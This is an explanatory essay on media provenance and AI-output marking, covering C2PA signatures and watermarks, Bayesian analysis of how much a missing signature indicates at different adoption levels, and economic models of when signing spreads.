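# What a missing signature tells you about AI outputs, and how much adoption that takes

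## What does a signature on an AI output prove?

Provenance is the record of where something came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. For digital files, the record is usually a mark that software can read. The mark may be a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check, or a watermark, a pattern built into the picture, sound or wording itself. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies have begun to mark photos, videos, text, logs of AI agents' actions, and AI model files. The best-known scheme for media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose open standard defines Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a file. Using the standard is optional, so many genuine files have no credentials.

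Suppose a news desk receives two photographs of the same flooded street. The first is a JPEG straight from a Google Pixel 10, whose camera app attaches Content Credentials to every photo it takes. In Google Photos, the editor sees the lines "Media captured with a camera" and "Info by Google LLC". Google says the second line names the company that provided and signed the information. The editor can conclude that a genuine copy of the camera app made the file and that nobody has altered the picture since, but not that the street flooded yesterday or that it is in the town the sender named. The phone would generally also sign a photo of a flood picture displayed on a good screen.

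The second photograph has no credentials, and she can conclude almost nothing from that alone. The sender may own an older phone or have taken a screenshot. A colleague may have removed the record to protect a source. The picture may also have come from an image generator that never added a mark, or whose mark someone removed. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) puts it, "missing credentials leave origin unresolved".

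### From the file to the trusted list

Checking the first photograph takes several steps, and none of them involves looking at what the picture shows.

Signing a file starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from the file with a fixed formula. In the widely used SHA-256, the string is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. C2PA's plain-language explainer compares the file and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

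The signer's software then combines the hash with a private key, which is a very large secret number, to produce the signature. A second number, the public key, goes with the private one, and its owner can hand it to anybody. In symbols:

signature = Sign(private key, Hash(file))

Verify(public key, Hash(file), signature) = pass or fail

The test passes only if that signature was made for that hash with the matching private key. Running the test does not reveal the private key, so being able to check signatures does not let anyone forge them.

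The checker also needs to know whose key made the signature, since anyone can generate a pair of keys and label them "Reuters". A certificate, which is itself a signed statement, ties the public key to a named holder. The certificate authority that issued it may in turn hold a certificate from a higher authority. The checker's software follows this chain upwards until it reaches an authority on a list it already trusts, as a web browser does with a website. C2PA keeps one such list for signers and another for time-stamping services, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* likens to notaries. These services sign the hash together with the time, so someone checking years later can see that the signature was made before the certificate expired.

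In Content Credentials, the signature covers the photo indirectly, through a hash. A C2PA white paper (2025) divides the signed record, called a manifest, into three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which ties the assertions to the signer; and a claim signature, which signs the claim. There are twenty standard assertions, and every manifest must contain two of them. One states what the signer did ("created", "edited", "published"). The other, the hard binding, holds the hash of the file. In the C2PA specification's example of an ordinary camera photo, the camera writes assertions containing details of itself, a thumbnail and the hashes, lists them in the claim, signs the claim, and embeds the manifest in the JPEG. If somebody later retouches the sky, the photo no longer matches the hash in the hard binding, and if they change the hash to match, the signature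 no longer verifies.

A failed signature check is evidence that something changed after signing, but the software cannot distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. A missing signature is not evidence of a change, because the file may never have been signed.

### What a pass supports

A pass supports one sentence: the holder of this key signed these bytes. Both halves of that sentence need some care.

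The holder of a signing key is often a machine. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes a design in which each Pixel 10 key signs only one image, so that nobody can link two photos to the same owner. The signature authenticates an app on a phone and leaves the photographer anonymous. C2PA's current rules allow only hardware and software products to sign manifests, and a publisher that wants its name on the record adds a separate identity assertion under a second certificate. A genuine key also does not guarantee a genuine photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, recounts how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature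 as valid.

A signature also may not cover the whole file. The standard lets a signer leave part of the file, called the exclusion range, out of the hash, for instance so that a photographer can later remove a location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS position in a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and a checking tool certified by C2PA displayed the false position without a warning. IPTC, which promotes the standard to publishers, says recent versions have dealt with the issues found in early ones. The security researchers disagree. They say version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

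Even if signing worked flawlessly, a signature would not prove that the content is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the plainest example, in which a valid manifest attributes an AI-generated image to a human. C2PA's own explainer states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A signature is still useful because it ties the signer to the content. A newspaper that signs a fabricated picture cannot later blame an impostor unless its key was stolen.

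Marks on AI outputs have a similar limit. When OpenAI's detector finds one of the company's marks, the result indicates that an OpenAI tool processed the file, but not whether the tool generated the picture or edited one that a user uploaded. A real photograph retouched in ChatGPT can therefore give the same result as a fully AI-generated image.

### How honest items lose their marks

Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, is stored alongside the content, in the same file or a separate one, so it is easily lost. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the manifest when they resize pictures. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design" because so many legitimate tools discard it. It also recommends that newsrooms remove a photo's existing manifest when it may reveal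 exactly where and when a source took the photo, then sign the file again with only the details they are willing to vouch for, until tools for redacting single details are common.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. An image generator makes small changes to pixel values, while a language model chooses words that follow a secret statistical pattern, and a detector with the right key looks for the pattern. Some watermarks carry only an identifier, which a checker can use to look up a stored copy of a lost manifest. Watermarks often survive screenshots and light edits, but heavy cropping, compression, paraphrase or translation can destroy them. Some outputs never had a watermark. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the European Union, so a paragraph that a student in Ohio copies from ChatGPT has no watermark to remove. OpenAI lets API customers choose whether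 to watermark their outputs, and warns that short passages and computer code provide little signal for a detector.

Tamper-evident logs record a series of events so that later changes can be detected. In the simplest design, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* suggests them for bank transactions and access to health records, and engineers now build them for AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as sending email. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such a log, does not aim for completeness. It guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder". An event may be missing because the action took a route that nobody had connected to the log, or because routine maintenance destroyed the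 entry. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a teaching case in which an auditor must decide whether a person approved a particular email. A storage migration has destroyed an hour of the server's log, so the verdict is "undecidable".

In attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement about what software the machine is running at a particular time. The Pixel's photo signatures depend on it. Before Google certifies a signing key, the phone's hardware must show that the device is genuine, that it started up in an approved version of Android, and that the request comes from the real camera app. The same technique can show which AI model a server is running. An older phone or other machine without the right chip cannot produce an attestation, even if its owner is honest. Lynch and Hanna note that only apps on devices with the necessary hardware and Android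 features can reach the Pixel camera's assurance level.

### Genuine, or made by AI?

People use these tools for two opposite purposes. Some marks certify that an item is genuine, such as the Pixel's signature on a photo or France Télévisions' signature on its daily news broadcast. Others label an item as made by AI, such as the credentials and watermark on a ChatGPT image. One field in a Content Credentials manifest, the digital source type, can serve either purpose. In C2PA's implementation guidance, a video generator sets it to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The Pixel 10 sets it to "computational capture" for its photos, which IPTC contrasts with the many implementations that focus on flagging AI content.

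A forger wants to add a mark of authenticity to a fake and remove any mark of AI origin. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) therefore conclude in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a mark of authenticity must be hard to forge, while a mark of AI origin must be hard to remove. A signature should become invalid when someone alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should remain after a fair amount of editing.

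A missing mark can also have opposite meanings. An unmarked photo looks like a possible fake if people expect real photographs to carry credentials, but like the work of a human with a camera if they expect AI images to carry labels. The editor's second photograph has neither kind of mark, so she could draw either conclusion. Which one deserves more weight depends on how many cameras sign their photos, how many generators mark their output, and how often each kind of mark is still readable when a file reaches her.

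In Google's answer, Lynch and Hanna propose sorting media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI". This avoids the contradiction, but the group without proof includes everything from decades of family snapshots to a deepfake whose maker deleted the label.

### Presence and absence

A checker with the public key and a trusted list can test a mark on a single file, and the result is just as reliable if hardly anyone else signs their files. She has no equivalent test for a missing mark. OpenAI lists innocent explanations for a search that finds nothing: the file may predate the company's marks, it may come from a product that does not add them, or conversion or sharing may have destroyed them. OpenAI also tells developers that such a result does not rule out another company's model. To weigh these explanations against concealment, the checker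 needs facts about other files, above all coverage, the share of relevant items that reach a checker with a readable mark.

Susser and colleagues find the same dependence when they consider enforcement. Users can delete signed metadata that would label their content as synthetic. To deter them, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as grounds for suspicion, which works only if tools attach provenance to all content, synthetic or not.

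Official advice on unsigned media is therefore noncommittal. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners advise against automatically trusting such media less, since people may withhold information for privacy or lack the technology. But they expect that large-scale use could make the public suspicious of files without credentials, and IPTC hopes it will. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent".

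But a missing signature can be informative even if signing is common only within a small group of photos. If a minister's office signs every picture it releases and keeps signed copies where anyone can find them, an unsigned picture attributed to the office stands out even if no one else signs anything. The NSA and its partners similarly observe that when someone consistently signs their own media, it is harder for others to pass off a fake image of that person as legitimate.

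## How much does a missing signature tell you at each level of adoption?

Suppose a news desk receives 1,000 photographs, and 100 of them are fake. Half of the 900 genuine ones arrive with a signature that the desk's software can read, and none of the fakes do. That leaves 550 photographs without a readable signature. Since 100 of those are fake, the chance that any one of them is fake is 18%, up from 10% for the whole batch. If 90% of the genuine photographs arrived with a readable signature, only 90 would be left with the 100 fakes, and the chance would be 53%. At 99%, nine genuine photographs would be left, and the chance would be 92%.

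The number of unsigned fakes is the same in all three cases. As adoption grows, fewer genuine pictures lack a signature, so a missing signature becomes stronger evidence that a picture is fake. In this example, most unsigned pictures are still genuine until coverage is close to 90%.

Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, define negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. A missing signature is evidence of this kind. They warn that the aphorism "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead. How badly it misleads depends on how likely the trace was to be there, which for signatures is the coverage.

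### The odds rule

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let p be the prior, here the probability that the item is fake given everything the checker knows apart from the signature. Let s be the coverage among genuine items, and f the share of fakes that carry a misleading signature, one that passes its check but supports a false conclusion. (For watermarks on AI output, the calculation runs the other way.)

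An item is fake and unsigned with probability p(1 − f), and genuine and unsigned with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(fake | no signature) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

Odds are easier to work with. The odds of a fake are the probability that the item is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

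odds of a fake afterwards = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − s)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a missing signature is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. The table shows its effect when no fake has a misleading signature (f = 0).

| Coverage of genuine items | Odds of a fake multiply by | Chance of a fake, if 1% before | If 10% before | If 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
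| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Each time the unsigned share of genuine items halves, the odds that an unsigned item is fake double. Going from no signing to 50% coverage therefore doubles the odds, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%. Misleading signatures make little difference while they are rare. If one fake in five had one, a missing signature at 90% coverage would multiply the odds by 8 instead of 10.

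The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, complains in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) that C2PA's trust model treats the lack of a signed claim as "an indication of untrustworthiness". At 10% coverage, shown in the top row, a checker would have almost no grounds for reading it that way. The paper's main example, though, is a warning for files whose manifest has been tampered with or signed by an untrusted party. The formula above does not apply to those files, because their manifest is defective rather than missing.

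*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a close variant of the formula to political recordings. It assumes that nobody can forge a manifest, and it adds an AI detector. Suppose 30% of recordings are synthetic, 90% of genuine ones carry a manifest, and the detector catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine recordings. An unsigned recording that passes the detector then has a 69% chance of being genuine. With no manifests in circulation, the figure would be 96%. The missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by 10 and the detector's pass divides them by 9.5, so the chance of a fake ends at 31%, close to the initial 30%.

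Multiplying in this way assumes that the two tests fail independently, which is doubtful here because heavy compression can both strip a manifest and make a detector fail. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* includes "evidence independence" among its principles so that people who combine signals look for shared failures.

### How much coverage is enough?

Suppose a checker will treat an item as fake only when she is at least c sure of it. The odds after the check must then reach c/(1 − c), and solving for coverage gives

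s ≥ 1 − (1 − f) × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − c)/c]

With c = 95%, f = 0 and a prior of 10% that the item is fake, the two brackets are 1/9 and 1/19, so coverage must be at least 1 − 1/171, or about 99.4%. With a prior of 1% it must be about 99.95%, and with a prior of 50% it must be about 94.7%. Because the required coverage depends on the prior, there is no single adoption threshold for relying on a missing signature.

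The right value of c depends on how bad each mistake is. Demanding 95% certainty before rejecting a picture makes sense if rejecting a genuine one is 19 times as bad as publishing a fake. An editor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should reject at 50%. With a prior of 10%, a missing signature gives that much certainty when coverage is about 89%.

Many checks lead to something milder than a rejection or an accusation, such as a question, and much lower coverage is enough to justify that. Suppose an editor could settle the matter by phoning the photographer, and that publishing a fake would be five times as bad as having to make the call. The call is then worth making whenever the chance of a fake is above 20%. With a prior of 10%, a missing signature raises the chance past that threshold once coverage reaches 56%.

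Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, use consequences of this kind to set thresholds for military commanders. They propose that a commander should be 95% sure an image is authentic before using force in a populated area, 85% sure in an uninhabited one, and 70% sure for a reversible response that involves no force. At 50% coverage, an unsigned image with a 10% prior probability of being fake has an 82% chance of being genuine, which meets only the 70% threshold.

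Very high coverage is also hard to verify, so a signing scheme can easily be good enough to make a missing signature strong evidence that an item isn't genuine without anyone knowing it. The multiplier has 1 − s in its denominator, so a small error in s near 100% changes the result a lot. Coverage of 99% gives a multiplier of 100, and 99.9% gives 1,000. If an auditor samples 300 genuine items at random and finds a readable signature on every one, true coverage could still plausibly be as low as 99%. To rule out anything below 99.95% with the same statistical confidence, the auditor would need about 6,000 genuine items without a single miss.

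### Signatures that get lost on the way

Coverage is the product of two rates:

coverage = signing rate × survival rate

The signing rate is the share of genuine items that somebody signs. The survival rate is the share of those signatures that a checker can still read when the item arrives. Suppose every genuine item is signed, but a third lose their signatures in transit. Coverage is then two-thirds, and a missing signature can at most triple the odds of a fake. A prior of 10% rises to 25%, and a prior of 1% to about 3%. Recruiting more signers can't improve on that, because everybody is already signing.

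A survival rate of r limits the multiplier to 1/(1 − r), and incomplete adoption lowers it further. If 95% of genuine items start with a signature and 95% of those signatures survive, coverage is about 90% and the multiplier is roughly 10. With only one of those losses, it would be 20.

In laboratory tests, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva marked AI-generated images, sound and video, then processed the files. C2PA signatures verified on 99.8% of untouched files, but on none after recompression and cropping, or after the kind of re-encoding that social platforms apply. A system that combined manifests with watermarks and other checks recognised 92% of items after the same treatment. If genuine photographs carried a similar combination, and it survived equally well, universal use would allow a multiplier of about 13.

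A watermark that leads to a stored manifest can raise survival, but the maker of the checking tool has to decide whether the recovered manifest counts as a readable mark. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's appearance and used to match it against a database). Only 20 gave high confidence. When a watermark leads to a manifest whose hash no longer matches the picture, they advise against showing the result to the public, because people may trust it too much. A cautious tool will therefore have lower coverage than a permissive one on the same files.

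In their flowchart, a file that an attacker has stripped of every mark ends in the same place as a file that nobody ever signed. They expect most files to end there until C2PA is more common.

Whether a signature survives also depends on how the picture was sent. WhatsApp removes metadata by default, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, so the multiplier from a missing manifest is close to 1 for a picture that came through WhatsApp, even if every camera signs its pictures. The editor can ask for the original file. Suppose the sender then supplies what he says is an untouched photo from a Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every picture. If that file has no signature, loss in transit can't explain why, and his account of the file is very doubtful. The picture may still show a real flood that somebody photographed with another phone.

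### When the signature is there

People sometimes dismiss signatures as worthless until nearly everybody signs. For missing signatures the table largely bears them out, at least where the prior is low and the checker wants to be sure. A signature that is present follows a different formula:

odds of genuine afterwards = (1 − p)/p × s/f

Suppose 1% of genuine items carry a readable signature and one fake in 100,000 carries a misleading one, so the ratio s/f is 1,000. If an item has a 10% chance of being fake before it is checked, finding a signature cuts that chance to about 0.01%, while finding none raises it to 10.1%.

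The imbalance arises because the editor's prior must equal the average of her two possible estimates after checking for a signature, weighted by how often each occurs. When nearly every item is unsigned, a missing signature cannot move her estimate far from the prior, but the rare signature can. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the same point without the mathematics, calling the practical implication of provenance "asymmetric" because it can raise confidence in verified content even if it cannot label everything else.

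The dismissive view is partly right, because a signature is strong evidence only if misleading signatures are much rarer than honest ones. Suppose coverage is 0.2% and one fake in 1,000 carries a misleading signature, so f = 0.1%. The ratio s/f is then only 2, and a signature lowers the chance of a fake from 10% to about 5%. With the same f and 90% coverage, the ratio would be 900. Low adoption therefore weakens the evidence when it leaves s close to f. A scheme with few users can still produce strong evidence, but it needs better protection against forgery than a popular one does.

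The share of signatures that mislead can be much larger than f, the share of fakes with valid signatures. In the example with a ratio of 2, f is one in 1,000, but about one signature in 19 is on a fake. To estimate the share that mislead, a checker also needs to know how many genuine items have valid signatures.

The value of f also differs between signers. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could generate an image, strip its marks, take a screen capture, and sign the capture with a valid certificate stolen from someone's device, adding a statement that a camera took the picture. They conclude that signing in a well-protected data centre can support high-confidence results, but that ordinary offline cameras cannot unless their makers build in secure hardware. A checker should therefore use a lower f for signatures from such a data centre than for those from a camera with weak protection.

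Of the three numbers, f is probably the hardest to measure, since a successful forgery is recorded as genuine. It is also likely to change, because forgers have little reason to steal keys until editors and platforms rely on signatures.

Loss in transit does less harm when a signature is present. If a platform strips 90% of honest signatures and 90% of misleading ones, s and f both fall to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same and a surviving signature is just as strong as evidence. A forger who signs a file after all the processing avoids some of the loss, which weakens that evidence somewhat.

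### Coverage of which items?

All of these results depend on measuring coverage in the group the item would belong to if the claim about it were true. Suppose an unsigned picture circulates as an official release from a government agency. The relevant figure is the share of the agency's real releases that reach a checker with a readable signature. If that share is 99% and the editor's prior probability that the picture is an impostor is 10%, the missing signature raises that probability to 92%. If she had used a figure for the whole web, say 0.2%, it would have stayed at 10%.

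The 92% is only the probability that the agency did not release that file, so the picture may still be a genuine photograph by a passer-by. The 99% covers only files that arrive intact, so it does not apply if the picture reached the editor as a screenshot. She would do better to look for the signed original on the agency's website. It would also help if the agency publicly promised to sign everything, because she would no longer have to guess its signing rate.

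Group boundaries are not always obvious. According to Kaye and Dixon, one camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions in certain cameras only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. Two photographers could then own the same model, but only one would have a camera that could sign, and it would sign every frame. A missing signature on a picture from that model would be informative only if the checker knew whether the owner's camera could sign.

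Published adoption figures may also use the wrong denominator. Ferrara proposes tracking "authenticity coverage", the share of high-reach media that carries verifiable provenance. That would be useful for following a scheme's progress, but high-reach media includes fakes, and s counts only genuine items. If 10% of items are fake and 81% of all items carry an honest signature, coverage among the genuine ones is 90%. The figure would also be little guide to coverage of low-reach media, such as a witness's phone video with 40 views. Ferrara recommends concentrating provenance where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information, evidence for courts and authorisations of payments. Some of those groups have so few sources that they could realistically reach near-complete coverage long before the web as a whole.

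### Putting numbers before a court

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest that digital evidence should be admissible in domestic courts if the checks on it yield a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favour of authenticity. A signature meets that standard when genuine items are at least ten times as likely as fakes to carry one, however rare signing is.

Their method of scoring real files is less convincing. It weights the result of each check, combines the results into a score L between 0 and 1, and uses L/(1 − L) as the likelihood ratio, although that formula converts a probability into odds. With the weights they list for domestic courts, a file that passes every check perfectly scores 0.748, which gives a ratio of about 3, so no file could reach 10. The score also counts only supporting evidence, so a missing manifest adds nothing to it, whether 1% or 99% of comparable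 genuine files would have had one.

Even with a correct likelihood ratio, a court needs a prior to work out the chance of a fake. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, observe that many texts teach forensic experts how to assess evidence as a likelihood ratio, but few explain what a judge or juror should do with it. An expert on signatures could testify about s and f, but the prior depends on the rest of the case. With different priors, the same multiplier of 10 can leave the chance of a fake at 9% or at 91%, as the table shows.

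Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, reaches similar conclusions for the International Criminal Court without figures. He worries that a party will dismiss authentic footage by suggesting that AI might have made it. He proposes three stages. First, the party offering an item gives a basic account of where it came from, including any manifest or watermark that is reasonably available. An opponent who wants a closer examination must then point to something concrete, such as an invalid manifest or a label that conflicts with the account. The judges order further review only after that, and in proportion to the problem.

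Under this proposal, a missing credential is not enough to trigger the review. Dashti calls it "ordinarily neutral", particularly for older, reposted or conflict-zone material, where few genuine items would have a readable signature, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But he says its weight depends on whether a credential should reasonably have existed and whether there is evidence that somebody removed it. An unsigned file from an institution that normally signs its recordings would therefore need an explanation, while a video from a witness's old phone would not.

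## Will honest parties keep signing until silence looks suspicious?

A missing signature is strong evidence of a fake only when nearly all genuine items carry one. An argument from economics suggests that honest people might bring this about on their own. Sellers with good products have a reason to prove their quality, and each one who does makes the silent sellers look worse, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to offer proof too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers stay silent.

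Suppose a magazine pays photographers more for pictures with less editing. For each picture, the photographer holds a signed record that scores the editing from 0 (software rebuilt the whole picture) to 1 (untouched). Scores are spread evenly across that range. A photographer can show the record or withhold it, but can't falsify it.

If nobody shows a record, the magazine pays for an average picture, with a score of 0.5. Photographers whose pictures score above 0.5 gain by showing their records. Once they do, the remaining pictures average 0.25, so the magazine cuts its price for them to match. Photographers whose pictures score between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by showing their records, and the average for the rest drops to 0.125. After ten rounds, only about one photographer in a thousand still hasn't shown a record.

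Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reaches the end of this process in one step. A seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that he has counted them. He may be vague but may not lie. If he announces "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have earned more by announcing "at least seven". If he announces nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So his best policy is to give the true number, even if he is a monopolist.

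*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the buyer's decision if the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

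### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that disclosure is free, buyers can verify what the seller discloses, they know he has the evidence, and they draw the right conclusion when he withholds it.

The main strength of digital signatures is that people can verify them, although even this can fail, as it did when the Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image. Signing is also often a burden or a risk. A photographer may need to buy a new camera, a newsroom has to manage certificates, and a source may reveal her location. People who receive a file usually don't know whether the sender could have signed it. The editor with the unsigned flood picture, for example, did not know what phone had taken it.

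Milgrom points out that the third assumption is strong because, in effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests a model in which the amount of data the salesman holds is random and the buyer can't check it, but leaves the model for others to explore.

He does consider a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A photographer who chooses which details to include in a manifest is in a similar position to the salesman. An editor can reasonably wonder about the details she left out, but can't conclude that each would have been damning.

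### Photographers who cannot sign

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines company managers who withhold earnings forecasts. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none. Jung and Kwon extended the model in 1988.

In the magazine example, suppose only a share q of photographers have equipment that makes signed records, and that having it is unrelated to how much they edit. The magazine can't tell who has it. Photographers with the equipment show their records if the score is above some cut-off t. Otherwise they stay silent, as do the photographers who have no records to show.

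At the cut-off, a photographer must be indifferent between showing her record and staying silent, so t equals the average score of all silent pictures. These come from photographers without the equipment, whose scores average 0.5, and from photographers with it whose scores are below t, which average t/2. So

t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

The solution is t = r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − q. The share of all photographers who stay silent also equals r.

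| Share able to sign | Those able stay silent if their score is below | Share of all photographers who sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Unravelling starts as before but stops early, because photographers with poor scores can stay silent and be mistaken for the few who lack the equipment to sign. If 1% of photographers can't sign, 10% stay silent, including that 1%. For 99% to sign, all but one in 10,000 would need to be able to. If 90% are able to sign, about a third of the silent photographers can't sign and the other two-thirds are hiding a poor score, but the magazine can't tell which are which.

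All the pictures in this example are genuine. If fakes were mixed in, silence would be worth less and more photographers would sign.

Photographers without the equipment might have another way to signal that their pictures are real. Grossman shows that a seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty instead, as long as buyers can later observe something that happens more often with bad products, such as a breakdown. Buyers then suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A photographer with an old phone could promise to refund her fee if the picture turned out to be fake. This would work only if fakes were usually discovered and she were still around to pay.

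### Buyers who trust silence too much

Unravelling can also stop because buyers are not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. The researchers also asked each player what they believed about the other.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Unless receivers got repeated feedback, many were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

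Suppose we change the magazine example so that every photographer can sign for free, but a quarter of magazines infer nothing from a missing signature and pay the average price of 0.5 for unsigned pictures. The other magazines price unsigned pictures correctly. Photographers with scores below 0.2 now do better by not signing, so a fifth of all pictures are unsigned. If half the magazines paid 0.5 for unsigned pictures, a third of all pictures would be unsigned.

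People need feedback to learn to suspect unsigned pictures, and they may get little of it outside the laboratory. An editor may never learn whether an unsigned picture she published was fake, and an ordinary viewer scrolling past hundreds of pictures a day gets even less feedback. Suspicion could therefore develop more slowly than it does in the laboratory, even where it would be justified.

### When signing costs something

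Buyers often care only whether a picture is genuine, not how much it has been edited. In that case, if signing is free, every genuine photographer who has the equipment will sign, because a proven picture is worth more than a doubtful one. Coverage falls short only because some photographers lack the equipment. When buyers care only about genuineness, the main obstacle to signing is cost.

Suppose that a picture is worthless if buyers take it for a fake, and that signing costs 30% of the value of a genuine one. One picture in ten is fake, and no fake carries a misleading signature. Buyers cut the price of an unsigned picture by the chance that it is fake.

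When nobody signs, the discount is 10%, so it isn't worth paying 30% to avoid it. At 50% coverage the discount is 18%, which is still too small, but at 80% it is 36% and signing is worthwhile. The discount equals the cost at about 74% coverage. This tipping point comes from the earlier formula for how much coverage a checker needs, replacing the checker's required certainty with the photographer's cost as a share of the loss from being taken for a fake.

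Below 74% adoption, photographers who sign lose money. As they give up, the discount on unsigned pictures shrinks and more of them give up, until nobody signs. Above 74%, each new signer increases the discount, which draws in more signers until every genuine picture is signed. If a publicity campaign raised adoption to 70%, it would fall back to zero after the campaign ended, but from 78% it would keep rising to 100% without the campaign.

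| Cost of signing (share of picture's value) | Tipping point if 1% are fake | If 10% are fake | If 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | none | none |
| 20% | 96% | 56% | none |
| 30% | 98% | 74% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 89% | 57% |

"None" means signing is worthwhile from the start. Signing is most likely to spread without outside help where fakes are common and honest parties lose a lot of money when wrongly suspected. Holiday photographs are nearly all genuine, and hardly anyone loses money when a stranger doubts one, so their owners have almost no reason to pay for a signature.

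Honest photographers do not necessarily gain from full adoption. In the main example, each loses 10% of a picture's value when nobody signs, but pays 30% when everybody does. The benefit goes to buyers, who can then identify every fake. A photographer could reasonably hope that the scheme is never widely adopted and still sign once it is.

Loss in transit makes the problem worse, because a photographer pays for every signature but benefits only from those that survive. If a third of signatures disappear, even universal signing produces a discount of only 25% on unsigned photos. A signer avoids that discount two times in three, which saves her about 17% on average, but signing costs her 30%. There is then no tipping point, and universal signing would collapse without outside support. Universal signing can sustain itself only if at least 81% of signatures survive. If 90% survive, the tipping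 point comes when 86% of genuine photographers sign.

Overly trusting buyers also raise the tipping point. If they moved only halfway from the prior to the correct probability, it would be 89% instead of 74% in the main example.

### Getting past the tipping point

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model technologies that benefit each user more as others adopt them. Often nobody adopts such a technology, even though a group of users would gain if they all adopted it together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem and argue that it is especially hard for technologies that prove who sent a message.

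Their example is an unsigned email to Bob that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her email, Bob should reject it, but if she never signs, he should accept it. When he doesn't know which is true, he has to treat all unsigned email alike. If he accepts all of it, he gives up the main benefit of signatures, and if he rejects all of it, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted them. He will start rejecting it only when the benefit outweighs losing those contacts.

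Senders and receivers each have a tipping point, and each side is waiting for the other. Alice gains little from signing while Bob still accepts unsigned email in her name.

The photographers in the last example all faced the same cost. If costs differ, adoption can start by itself and then stall. Suppose costs range evenly from nothing to 60% of a picture's value, so the average is still 30%. The initial discount of 10% persuades the sixth of photographers whose costs are below that. Their signatures raise the discount slightly, which brings in a few more, and adoption settles at about 20%. The tipping point rises to 91%. A scheme could stay at 20% for years, with satisfied users but no prospect of making silence suspicious.

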